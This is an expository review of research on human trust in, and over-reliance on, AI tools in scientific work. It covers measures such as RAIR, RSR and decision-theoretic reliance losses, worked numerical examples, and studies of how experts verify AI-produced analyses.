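# Expert trust in AI tools: interfaces, documentation and over-reliance in scientific and safety-relevant work

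## What is calibrated trust, and how is over-reliance measured?

Research on trust in AI tools examines how people decide whether to act on an AI system's output, and how well those decisions match the output's quality. It grew out of older work on autopilots, ship navigation and factory control, which aimed to help operators judge when to leave a machine alone and when to take over. Scientists, engineers, physicians and analysts now face a similar judgement when they use AI to read scans, write code, search the literature or analyse data. They can accept a wrong output or reject a correct one, and a change that reduces one error can easily increase the other.

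A biologist might give an AI agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as code and file search) the data from a two-year experiment on mice. An hour later, she has twenty pages of analysis, with plots, working code and the conclusion that the treatment makes a certain gene more active. She could read the pages in forty minutes, but redoing the work would take her most of a week. If the conclusion is wrong and she plans next year's experiments around it, she will lose a year of work.

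### Attitude and act

Her *trust* is an attitude, the expectation that the agent will help her reach her goal in a situation where its failure could hurt her. Her *reliance* is what she does, such as putting the plot in a paper or ordering reagents for the follow-up. The distinction comes from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definitions much later work borrows. In its account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the machine, and that intention leads to reliance, but other factors can interfere at every step. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

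People can also rely on advice they do not trust. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that a client can distrust a bank adviser and still conclude that following the advice is the best option. Similarly, a biologist with a deadline may rely on an analysis that she does not trust at all. Nobody can therefore safely infer trust from behaviour, or behaviour from trust. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues distinguish both from trustworthiness, which is a property of the tool, not of the person using it.

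A user can hope to know a tool's *demonstrated reliability*, which is how often it has been right on a stated kind of task under stated conditions. If the agent was right 90% of the time on tidy textbook datasets, the biologist has only a rough idea of how well it will do on her mouse samples, which were sequenced in three batches, one of them late.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) set out the terms that human-factors researchers came to use for these errors. *Misuse* is over-reliance on automation, which can make people monitor a machine badly or decide badly. *Disuse* is the neglect of a machine that could have done the job. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) defines it simply as under-use. Lee and See give examples of both. Pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 did not take manual control even as it crashed the plane. The crew of the cruise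 ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. By contrast, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

The terms are slightly narrower when applied to AI outputs. *Over-reliance* means accepting wrong outputs when the user could have done better by checking or by deciding alone. *Under-reliance* means rejecting or ignoring correct outputs because of overconfidence, habit or algorithm aversion, which is a reluctance to use algorithms after seeing them err. Accepting a wrong answer that no available check would have exposed therefore doesn't count as over-reliance.

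*Automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself, is a common cause of over-reliance. It causes two kinds of error. Suppose the agent attributes the gene's activity to the treatment, but the biologist's own lab notebook shows that all the treated mice were sequenced on a different day from the rest. If she accepts the attribution without opening the notebook, she makes an error of *commission* by following wrong advice despite having evidence against it. Now suppose one sample was contaminated and the agent's analysis doesn't mention it. If she takes the lack of a warning to mean that all is well, and so doesn't plot the raw data and see the odd values, she makes an error of *omission*.

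Experiments mostly measure errors of commission. They show participants a question and an AI answer every time, so participants already know where to look.

### Calibration, and why a good average is not enough

Lee and See define *calibration* as the correspondence between a person's trust and the automation's actual capabilities. Trust that exceeds those capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. Their account requires more than getting the overall level of trust right, though a fair amount of the literature treats calibration as only that.

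Suppose the biologist's agent gets 98% of its file handling and plotting right but only 60% of its causal interpretations, and she regards everything it produces as about 80% likely to be right. Her trust is nearly correct on average, but she will re-check plots that didn't need it and accept interpretations that she should have checked. Lee and See call this poor *resolution*, meaning that a wide range of capability corresponds to a narrow range of trust. They also describe trust as having high *functional specificity* when a person trusts particular functions of a system to different degrees, and high *temporal specificity* when trust changes as the system's capability changes, for example after a software update or when the data are of an unfamiliar kind. *Calibrated trust* in the full sense requires good resolution and both kinds of specificity, so that trust matches the tool's reliability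 from task to task and as it changes over time.

Lee and See describe three kinds of information on which a user could base such fine-grained trust: what the automation has done so far (performance), how it works (process) and why its designers built it (purpose). Demonstrated reliability is performance information. Trust based on only one of the three kinds tends to be fragile.

Trust can also match reliability by luck. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust *warranted* when the tool's trustworthiness caused it. If the biologist trusts the agent because its prose is smooth, and the agent happens to be accurate, her trust is at the right level but unwarranted. If the next version writes just as smoothly but makes more errors, her trust will not change. This suggests that measuring trust at a single point in time is not enough,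 and that researchers also need to test whether users' trust changes when the tool's quality changes but its appearance stays the same.

They add two requirements that are easy to overlook. First, trust always concerns a *contract*, a particular thing the user expects the tool to uphold, and anyone discussing trust should name it. "The code runs", "no samples were dropped without notice" and "the statistical test suits the design" are separate contracts, and an agent can keep the first and break the third. Second, trust requires risk, which means the user must regard a bad outcome as both undesirable and possible. Experiments in which participants stand to lose only a few cents meet this requirement poorly.

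Jacovi and colleagues also describe a thought experiment in which two models each get half of a set of yes/no questions right. One answers at random, while the other is biased so that it does well on some kinds of case and badly on others. An explanation that reveals which kinds are which lets users anticipate when the second model will be right, even though its overall accuracy has not changed. They conclude that trust in a model's correctness depends less on its general performance than on access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones. If so, studies should measure whether people accept the right outputs and reject the wrong ones, case by case.

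### Answer, see the advice, answer again

The easiest measures to collect are based on counts. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) describes the usual ones. The *agreement fraction* is the share of final decisions that match the system's. The *switch fraction* is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the system's answer. *Accuracy* is the share of final decisions that are correct. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure whether people relied on AI appropriately. Of these, 16 used accuracy, 8 used the agreement fraction and 8 used the switch fraction.

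Neither the agreement fraction nor accuracy accounts for what the person would have done without the AI. The standard remedy, borrowed from older research on human advisers, is to have participants answer alone, see the AI's answer, and then answer again, when they can change their answer. Twenty of the 22 experiments used some version of this.

For questions with two possible answers, the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the person's final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues discard the four in which the AI's answer matches the person's first one. If all three answers match, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves, and abandoning an answer that the AI shared can hardly be called reliance. In the other four, the AI disagrees with the person's first answer. If the person was wrong and the AI was right,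 switching is correct and keeping the first answer is under-reliance. If the person was right and the AI was wrong, keeping the first answer is correct and switching is over-reliance. Each of these two kinds of disagreement gives one rate.

**Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** = cases in which a wrong user moves to the right AI answer ÷ all cases in which the user began wrong and the AI was right

**Relative self-reliance (RSR)** = cases in which a right user resists a wrong AI answer ÷ all cases in which the user began right and the AI was wrong

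RAIR and RSR each range from 0 to 1. The share of harmful advice that a user followed is 1 minus RSR, and the share of useful advice that the user did not follow is 1 minus RAIR.

Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant judged 16 reviews twice, before and after seeing the AI's verdict, and earned 12 cents for every correct decision on top of a base payment. Among those who saw only the AI's verdict, RSR was 72% and RAIR was 30%. They rejected most of the bad advice, but they also rejected 70% of the good advice that could have corrected them, so under-reliance was a larger problem in this group than over-reliance.

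The experiment also shows how much the choice of cases matters. The underlying model was right about 86% of the time, but the researchers picked eight reviews it got right and eight it got wrong, so that they had enough wrong advice to measure how participants responded to it. A participant who knew the 86% figure and reasonably followed every verdict would have scored an RSR of zero.

### One hundred cases

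The relation between these numbers is easiest to see with made-up ones. An expert and an AI answer the same 100 yes/no questions, perhaps whether a given change in gene activity is real. Both are right on 60. Only the AI is right on 20, only the expert is right on 10, and both are wrong on the remaining 10. The expert alone would score 70% and the AI alone 80%. Assume that the expert never abandons an answer that the AI shares. Then, out of 100:

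final correct answers = 60 + 20 × RAIR + 10 × RSR

| What the expert does in the 30 disagreements | RAIR | RSR | Final accuracy | Final agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 1 | 0 | 80% | 100% |
| Never follows the AI | 0 | 1 | 70% | 70% |
| Follows 16 of its 20 right answers and 4 of its 10 wrong ones | 0.8 | 0.6 | 82% | 90% |
| Follows half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% | 85% |
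| Follows half of its right answers and none of its wrong ones | 0.5 | 1 | 80% | 80% |
| Follows half of its right answers and all of its wrong ones | 0.5 | 0 | 70% | 90% |
| Always picks the right side | 1 | 1 | 90% | 90% |

Agreement alone does not distinguish good reliance from over-reliance. In the rows with 90% agreement, one expert does as well as anyone could in this set-up, one resisted six of the ten wrong answers, and one resisted none and gained nothing from having the AI. Accuracy alone is not enough either, because an expert who resists none of the wrong answers and an expert who resists all of them can both be 80% accurate. The AI could replace the first with no loss, and the second wastes half of the AI's useful advice.

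In a yes/no task, the accuracy and agreement figures together are enough to work out how many switches were good and how many were bad. The expert who scored 82% gained 12 points over working alone, so good switches outnumbered bad ones by 12 per 100 cases. Agreement with the AI rose from 70% to 90%, so there were 20 switches per 100 cases, 16 good and 4 bad. This calculation requires the expert's unaided accuracy and initial agreement with the AI, which can be measured only from the expert's first answers.

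An older measure, which Raees and Papangelis found in ten of their 22 studies, counts every case where both the AI and the final answer were wrong as over-reliance. The expert who never follows the AI was independently wrong on 10 of the 20 questions the AI got wrong. This measure would give that expert an over-reliance rate of 50%, even though the AI had no effect on the expert's answers.

RSR avoids that absurdity, but it leaves out the ten questions that the expert and the AI both got wrong, and some of those may involve real over-reliance. If the AI's agreement led an uneasy expert to skip a check that would have exposed the error, the AI did harm that RSR does not count.

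The difficulty is worse for the biologist with her twenty pages. She used the agent to avoid doing the analysis herself, so she has no first answer and her RSR is undefined. A researcher could make her do the analysis first, but then each data point would take a week. The time needed to verify an agent's work makes trust necessary and also makes over-reliance slow to measure. This is probably a large part of why the evidence relies heavily on short tasks with known answers and on lay people. Of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 used novices.

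Still, where researchers can compute both rates, the results do differ. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that example-based explanations raised RAIR, the rate of taking good advice, compared with explanations that highlight features, but lowered RSR, the rate of refusing bad advice, compared with no explanation. A single score can hide this difference. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations improved an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, with no clear reduction in over-reliance. When the advice was wrong, participants corrected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

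### Following too often, or following at the wrong moments

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a contradiction in how reliance is usually measured. Teams of people and AI often perform better than the people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people should follow the AI more. Yet when researchers tally the teams' errors, most come from accepting wrong AI answers, which suggests the opposite.

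The 75% expert in the table shows how this happens. This expert would have scored 80% by following the AI every time, yet counting errors makes over-reliance look like the bigger problem. Of the 25 final errors, 15 coincide with a wrong AI answer (ten shared from the start and five adopted later), and only ten come from rejecting a correct one.

Their way out is to separate how *often* a person follows the AI from how *well* the person chooses the occasions. The reliance level, γ, is the probability that the final answer is the AI's, given that the AI's answer differs from the person's own:

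γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's answer)

They compare it with the γ of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information, draws every correct inference from it and picks whichever answer has the higher expected payoff. A person with a higher γ than this over-relies, and one with a lower γ under-relies. The shortfall in score then splits into two parts:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

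discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ

Here B is the person's actual score and R is the ideal decision-maker's. Rᵐ is what the ideal decision-maker would score if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the person did. Δ is the most that combining the person and the AI could add, which is R minus the higher of their separate scores.

In the 100-question example, an ideal decision-maker who could always tell which side was right would follow the AI in 20 of the 30 disagreements and score 90, so Δ is 10. The expert who always follows the AI has a reliance loss of 1 and no discrimination loss. The 75% expert follows the AI in only 15 disagreements, which is too few. Someone who also followed it 15 times, but chose those cases perfectly, would have scored 85. The 75% expert therefore has a reliance loss of 0.5 and a discrimination loss of 1.

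The 82% expert follows the AI 20 times, which is the ideal number, and so has no reliance loss. The entire shortfall of 0.8 comes from following the AI four times when it was wrong and rejecting it four times when it was right. Schemmer and colleagues would count four instances of over-reliance, while Guo and colleagues would say that the expert does not over-rely. The case-by-case count is closer to what most people mean by over-reliance, but Guo and colleagues' decomposition is more useful for choosing a remedy, because a general warning to trust the AI less would not help this expert tell when the AI is wrong.

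Real data seem to follow this pattern. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions from a law-school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The original paper had found that explanations did not improve the results and had suggested over-reliance as the reason. In the reanalysis, participants followed the AI more than an ideal decision-maker would have, but this accounted for very little of their performance loss. Nearly all of it was discrimination loss, which came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

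All of this depends on what the person could have known. The ideal score of 90 assumes that each case contains some clue to which side is right. Without such clues, the best policy would be to follow the AI in all 30 disagreements and accept ten errors, and an RSR of zero would be sensible. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge this for errors without any pattern. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) combine both standards in one definition: people should rely on a system where it is more accurate than humans, and ideally should reject its advice whenever it is wrong. A user who knows some error rates can meet the first standard. Perhaps nobody can meet the ideal, and Guo and colleagues handle this uncertainty by estimating upper and lower bounds for the best attainable score.

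### What a questionnaire can tell

Counting how often people follow an AI measures reliance, but much of the literature presents the results as findings about trust. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are different concepts that researchers measure in largely the same way. In a typical experiment, researchers vary how trustworthy the AI is, record how often people follow it, and treat the result as evidence about either concept.

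The difference between trust and reliance matters in practice. Suppose a laboratory required a second analyst to redo every AI analysis before anyone used it. Reliance on the tool might become appropriate while the scientists' trust in it stayed as misplaced as before, which could cause problems whenever the second analyst was absent. Counts of accepted outputs would show an improvement, and someone who took them for a measure of trust would wrongly conclude that trust had become better calibrated.

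Benk and Sokol also raise a deeper objection, that calibration assumes someone knows which outputs are correct and that the goals and options stay fixed while the user decides. They think the framework of Guo and colleagues works "because, and only when, the decision problem is already settled". Raees and Papangelis raise a related problem: generative AI outputs often have no fixed right answer and can be correct to varying degrees. The objection seems about half right for the biologist. Researchers could measure over-reliance on the AI for whether the code dropped any samples and whether the test suits the design, because both questions have answers, but whether this gene was worth asking about has no such answer, so RSR cannot cover it. The objection limits where the measures apply, and Benk and Sokol claim no more than that, since they accept trust calibration for well-defined problems.

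Researchers can study trust as an attitude by asking people about it directly. Schemmer and colleagues had participants rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale. Such ratings are evidence of how people regard a tool, and researchers can compare them between groups or over time. They also predict behaviour to some extent. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who gave higher ratings tended to follow the AI's recommendation more often. The correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice.

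Following advice shows only that a person agreed with it, and a high trust rating doesn't indicate whether that advice was good. In the hotel-review experiment, average trust was 4.45 among people who saw only the verdict and 4.40 among those who also saw an explanation. RAIR, however, rose from 30% to 39%, a change at the usual threshold of statistical significance. A researcher who had only the questionnaire would have concluded that the explanations had no effect.

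Lee and See report a surprising result from a study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, which used a questionnaire to measure complacency, a general readiness to trust automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. This is only one study, but it gives reason to doubt that trust scores can identify careless users.

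A questionnaire, even a well-designed one, also cannot establish calibration, because calibration is a relation between trust and reliability and a questionnaire measures only trust. If the biologist rates her trust in the agent at six out of seven, someone still has to test the agent on data like hers to find out whether six is too high.

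## How do experts come to trust outputs they cannot easily check?

The biologist is unlikely to run that test, because assembling several datasets like her own with known answers would take longer than redoing the analysis. Instead, she redraws one plot herself, remembers that the agent did well last month, notices that it reached the conclusion she expected, and asks a colleague, who likes the tool. None of this verifies the twenty pages, though any of it might give her a good reason to trust them.

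### Unchecked reliance is normal in science

It is normal for a scientist to use results she hasn't checked. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, gives the example of a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years, collecting the data took perhaps 50 more, and one group spent about 60 analysing roughly a third of the data. Many of the 99 would not have known how their co-authors arrived at a given number in the paper.

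Hardwig argues that relying on others in this way can be rational. A person can have good reasons to believe a claim without having any of the evidence for it, if she has good reasons to think that somebody else has that evidence. Her reasons are then about the other person, for instance that he has done the necessary work. Hardwig even holds that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational, because someone who insisted on assessing everything personally would have cruder and less reliable beliefs. Scientists don't usually repeat each other's experiments unless the result matters and something about it seems "fishy".

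This applies only partly to an AI agent. Hardwig expects peers to expose each other's bias and bad faith because they can test each other's arguments, but only the biologist has read her agent's twenty pages. And Hardwig's layman often cannot do the expert's work, whereas the biologist could redo the analysis in a week. So it can be rational for her to accept the analysis without checking it, if she has good reasons to think the agent gets this kind of analysis right. That doesn't settle whether redoing it would be worth the week.

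The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research laboratory, interviewed 17 natural, applied and social scientists for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026. It grouped their concerns about trust into validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. Several said that they check AI answers against the original papers rather than accept summaries at face value. These habits are self-reported, and the group is small and may be unusually interested in the subject, since Ai2 builds research agents and found the interviewees through earlier survey work.

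### What a check costs and what it buys

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that over-reliance is closer to a choice than to a bias people cannot help. In their account, people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what they would gain, and accept the AI's answer when the effort doesn't seem worth it. This effort is the *verification cost*, the time, skill and work needed to find out whether an output is right.

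A simplified version of the idea fits on one line. A check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

where p is the probability that the output is wrong, d is the probability that the check would expose the error, L is the loss from acting on a wrong output, and c is the cost of the check. The biologist stands to lose a year, or about 250 working days. Redoing the analysis costs five days and, let us assume, would expose any error. It is worth doing if she thinks the chance of an error is above 5/250, or 2%. Plotting the raw data takes half a day and might expose half of the possible errors, so it is worth doing if that chance is above 0.4%.

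An expert deciding whether to check an agent's output doesn't know how likely it is to be wrong, so she estimates this from her trust in the agent. If she trusts the agent too much, she can correctly weigh the effort of checking against its benefit and still skip a check she needed.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 people recruited online. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only its answer, and others also saw its proposed path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the answer was wrong, the path ran through a wall, so anyone who traced the path could catch the error.

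The highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes. It reduced over-reliance in the largest, a 50 × 50 grid, where solving the maze alone was hard and tracing a highlighted line was much easier. When the researchers gave the same path in words ("left, up, right"), participants had to map it onto the maze step by step, and over-reliance was no lower than with no explanation. In a small exploratory study, the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

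This is good evidence that over-reliance depends on effort and rewards, at least among lay people solving mazes. It is weaker evidence about explanations in general, because people could check these ones conclusively by seeing whether the path crossed a wall. Few explanations of a gene-expression analysis reveal their own errors so reliably.

People's own reasons for not checking fit the account fairly well. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week and collected 936 examples of such use. The most common reason for not thinking critically about an output, given by 83 participants, was that they trusted the tool for the task (a low estimate of p). Fifty-eight said the output was difficult to inspect, for example because they didn't know the subject (a high c or a low d),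 55 said the task was trivial (a low L), and 44 said they had no time. However, 116 said they did think critically because they wanted to avoid a bad outcome.

High stakes can also lead people not to use AI at all, since a check afterwards has little value if a mistake is irreversible. In *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 scientists who work in laboratories and in the field. Some would not risk an AI error in certain set-ups, such as surgery to implant sensors in the brains of rodents.

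### Spot checks

Experts can also check an output partially, as professionals did in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave 22 analysts at a large software company analyses that an AI tool had produced from real datasets. Most of these analyses contained an error. The analysts could see the AI's explanation, its code, and the data before, during and after each step. The researchers told them that an intern had used the AI and wasn't sure of the result, and made them alert to errors with a practice task that contained a planted one.

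In 41 of 52 attempts, the analysts began by examining the procedure the AI had followed. They usually turned to the data, and to whether the numbers made sense, only after something had bothered them. In 17 of the 31 cases where an analyst had noticed an issue but not yet confirmed it, the analyst next looked mainly at the data.

Checking the procedure can miss errors that are visible only in the data, though it is a natural place to start. In one task, the AI had to find the five top-rated Nivea products. Its steps looked sensible, but it left out "Nivea Men", which the dataset listed as a separate brand. An analyst who read only the steps would have had no reason to object.

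Checking results against the data is better, though it proves less than people may expect. Suppose the biologist picks 30 of the agent's results at random, checks each one thoroughly and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of 30 clean checks is (1 − p)³⁰. The upper 95% confidence limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

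If an expert checks 30 outputs and finds no errors, the error rate could still be nearly 10%. It may be far lower, but 30 checks are too few to show that. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks.

| Random checks, all clean | Highest error rate still allowed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

An error rate that seems acceptable for a single result may be too high for a conclusion that depends on many of them. If a conclusion depends on 20 steps and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, all 20 are right 82% of the time. At 9.5% per step, that falls to 14%.

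The 9.5% limit is also optimistic, because the calculation assumes that every check exposes the error if there is one and that the results are independent. If checks catch only half of the errors, the limit becomes 19%. If thirty numbers all come from one table with mislabelled samples, checking them is closer to one check than to thirty.

Random selection is probably the assumption that fails most often, because people check what is easy to check. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (Gautam and Choi, 2026), 15 researchers, most of them doctoral students, thought aloud for 60 to 90 minutes while they explored literature with AI tools. Eight repeatedly verified authors' names, years and citations, sometimes the same ones several times. Those details take seconds to confirm, but it takes much longer to check whether a paper supports the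 claim the AI cites it for. One participant, a neuroscientist, described citations that were surely real but unrelated to the topic.

The agent described earlier gets 98% of its plots and file handling right but only 60% of its causal interpretations. If the biologist checks 30 plots, she has a 55% chance of finding nothing wrong, and she would then still know nothing about the interpretations. If she checks six interpretations instead, she has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. She would learn more from checking the interpretations, though it might well take longer.

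### The tool's record

A user who has worked with a tool for months has seen many of its outputs. That record is a good guide if the earlier tasks resembled the present one, the tool hasn't changed since, and the user found out when it was wrong. If 20 of 100 outputs were wrong and she noticed only 10 of the errors, she will think the tool is right 90% of the time, when the true figure is 80%. The errors she missed are also likely to be subtle ones, in well-written answers that gave her no reason to check.

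A tool's track record also depends on which tasks people give it. Ten of the 15 researchers in Gautam and Choi's study used AI only for low-stakes work, such as getting an overview of a field, and did the core research themselves. This is a sensible precaution, but a year of good overviews is weak evidence of how well the tool would do core research.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people consider which tasks an AI tool has failed on, as well as how often it has failed. Each of the 577 US adults in the study watched a tool attempt ten diagrams, ranging from a chain of three boxes to seven boxes with a fork. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid money for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for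 each success.

More errors lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids did not differ significantly between people who had seen the tool fail on easy diagrams (23 cents on average) and those who had seen it fail on hard ones (25 cents). The researchers had expected failures on easy tasks to put people off more, and these failures did slightly lower participants' ratings of how useful AI would be to them.

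Someone who cared only about the average payoff, and who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate it had just shown, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents, a drop of 20 cents. The actual bids dropped by only 6 cents. The comparison is rough, since participants now had to write the instructions themselves and may have doubted their own ability. Still, the small drop looks like the poor resolution that Lee and See describe, in which trust varies too little with capability. The result for easy and hard tasks needs more caution because it concerns average bids. Some participants could have bid less on the kind of diagram that the tool got wrong and more on the rest without this showing in the average.

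Researchers in their own fields seem to react more sharply. For 11 of the 15 participants in the think-aloud study, trust remained unstable, and they had to rebuild it by verifying again. The neuroscientist recalled telling ChatGPT that a citation didn't exist and getting an apology and new references. Another participant had quit using AI tools after repeatedly getting confident answers that had little to do with the question. Quitting may have been good calibration or under-reliance. Gautam and Choi did not set out to score the tools' answers, so their study doesn't show which.

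### Agreement with what the expert already believes

Experts can spot some errors using what they already know, because an output that contradicts it is often wrong. In Gu and colleagues' study, one analyst spotted an error because they knew that *Jurassic World* is not a Bollywood film. Another went back to look at the procedure because 2,800 flights in a day "felt like a lot". Ai2 reports something similar from its work with researchers at Providence, a US hospital group. Its AutoDiscovery system, which searches data for surprising hypotheses, produced some that were statistically striking but made little biological or clinical sense. The system became much more useful once the researchers had added their own knowledge.

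Prior knowledge is less helpful when the output agrees with it. In the hundred made-up cases from the previous section, the expert alone was right on 70 and the AI was right on 80. They agreed on 70, and 60 of those shared answers were right. An answer they agreed on was right 86% of the time, modestly better than the AI's 80%. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 90%. If the expert had been wrong on every question that the AI got wrong, it would have been 78%, and agreement would have been no reason for extra trust.

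An expert and an AI can make the same error for several reasons. Both may have learned a mistaken assumption from the same literature, or the expert may have revealed the hoped-for answer in the request. Some scientists Ai2 interviewed worried about tools that retrieve only the studies supporting a favoured hypothesis, because such a tool's agreement would just repeat the scientist's own view.

An expert's expectation of the result may even come from the AI. One analyst in the study by Gu and colleagues had to verify how many items bought in November had been returned. The AI had counted units, although the question was about distinct products. The analyst looked through the original data, used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the result should look like, and approved the result when it matched. Another analyst was sceptical of a results table at first, but compared it with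 the AI's explanation and code and wrongly decided that it "looked more or less correct". Both put in real effort, but they checked the AI's work partly against the AI's own account of it.

The biologist rechecks a result only when it surprises her, so over time the errors left in her work will mostly be ones that fit her theory.

### What colleagues say

Asking a colleague takes little time, and the colleague may have spent a week on checks that the biologist has no time to do. But, as Hardwig points out, consulting other experts about an expert only extends one's dependence. The chain is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. If five people in a department recommend an agent because a sixth once tested it on yeast data, all five recommendations rest on one test, which covered only yeast.

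A colleague's recommendation of an AI tool is only as good as the checking behind it. It is the best guide to the tool's reliability when the colleague used the tool on a similar task and had some way of finding its errors. A colleague who says "It saves me hours" is describing the tool's speed, which is not evidence that its outputs are correct.

Experts may also trust an AI's summary of a paper more than they should because they respect the paper's authors. All 15 researchers in Gautam and Choi's study judged the tools' output partly by social cues, above all whether they knew and respected a paper's authors. When they didn't know the authors, they relied more on the paper's methods, citation count, journal and relevance. These are reasonable ways to judge a paper, but they are not evidence that the AI summarised it correctly or chose it for a good reason.

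Often the colleague has used AI, and the person receiving the advice sees only the combined result. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*. They recruited 157 people online to play students planning their courses with a human adviser. In half of the versions, the adviser missed an invalid choice. The adviser then found the mistake in a rule book, found it by consulting an AI assistant, or was alerted to it by an AI monitoring the conversation, depending on the version. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule and had no way to check it.

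Participants trusted the adviser less after a mistake and were less willing to use the adviser again, even though the mistake was always corrected. Their trust in the AI did not rise when the AI caught the mistake. It made no significant difference whether the adviser had called on the AI or the AI had stepped in by itself.

Catching one mistake is weak evidence that a tool is reliable, so the participants' response may have been reasonable. The AI in this simulation never made an error, the participants were lay people in a low-stakes setting, and the study was too small to rule out modest effects. If the pattern holds among scientists, though, a researcher who admits that a tool caught her mistake would lose some standing without improving the tool's reputation. That would give her a reason to keep quiet, and her colleagues would hear less about what the tool can do.

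### Confidence in oneself

For each task, Lee and colleagues asked participants how confident they were in the AI's ability to do it, their own ability to do it without AI, and their ability to evaluate the output. Participants said they had thought critically on 59% of the tasks. Each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with roughly half the odds of critical thinking. The odds were about 30% higher for each extra point of confidence in their own ability, and about 36% higher for each extra point of confidence in evaluating the output. General trust in generative AI made no detectable difference after controlling for the task-specific ratings, which suggests that people decide whether to scrutinise an output task by task.

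In the survey, greater confidence in the tool was correlated with less checking, both self-reported by a broad group of workers that included programmers, teachers and a nurse. Less checking is not always over-reliance, since someone can reasonably skim a grammar correction if the tool is good at grammar. But it makes over-reliance more likely where confidence in the tool is misplaced.

Self-confidence is a good guide to the extent that it reflects skill at judging the output. Some participants who doubted that they could check grammar or write a legal letter accepted whatever the AI produced. By Hardwig's reasoning, this could be rational if the tool is better at the job than they are, but the people with the most reason to defer to it are also the least able to notice when they shouldn't.

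Experts can also lack some of the knowledge they need to check an output. Several of Gu and colleagues' analysts knew data well but not Python, the programming language the AI used. Some could pick out key words or the main points of the code. One worked out the steps of the analysis in SQL, a database language, and compared them with the AI's explanation and the comments in its code. Two who couldn't follow the code preferred to read the AI's plain-English explanation, which one of them found "very concrete and precise". But an explanation may not match the calculation. In one task, the AI's text mentioned some faulty budget figures, but its calculation did nothing about them. The biologist is in a similar position if she knows mouse genetics thoroughly but the statistics of sequencing batches only slightly. Her well-earned confidence in genetics may carry over to the statistics without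 her noticing.

Experts develop the skill that justifies such confidence largely by doing the work themselves. Most of the doctoral students in the think-aloud study were advanced, and many had learned to do research before AI tools were common. Later students may not have that advantage. One early-career biologist told Ai2 that they deliberately limited their use of AI while they were still learning the skills they hoped to teach to future students.

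## Can a better interface raise trust without raising reliability?

Suppose the developers of the biologist's agent change how it presents its results but leave the underlying model alone, so it makes the same mistakes as often as before. The twenty pages now arrive as a typeset report in clearer prose, with numbered figures and green ticks beside the completed steps, and the biologist can send any figure to her manuscript with one click. She has learned nothing new about whether the analysis is right, so her trust should not change.

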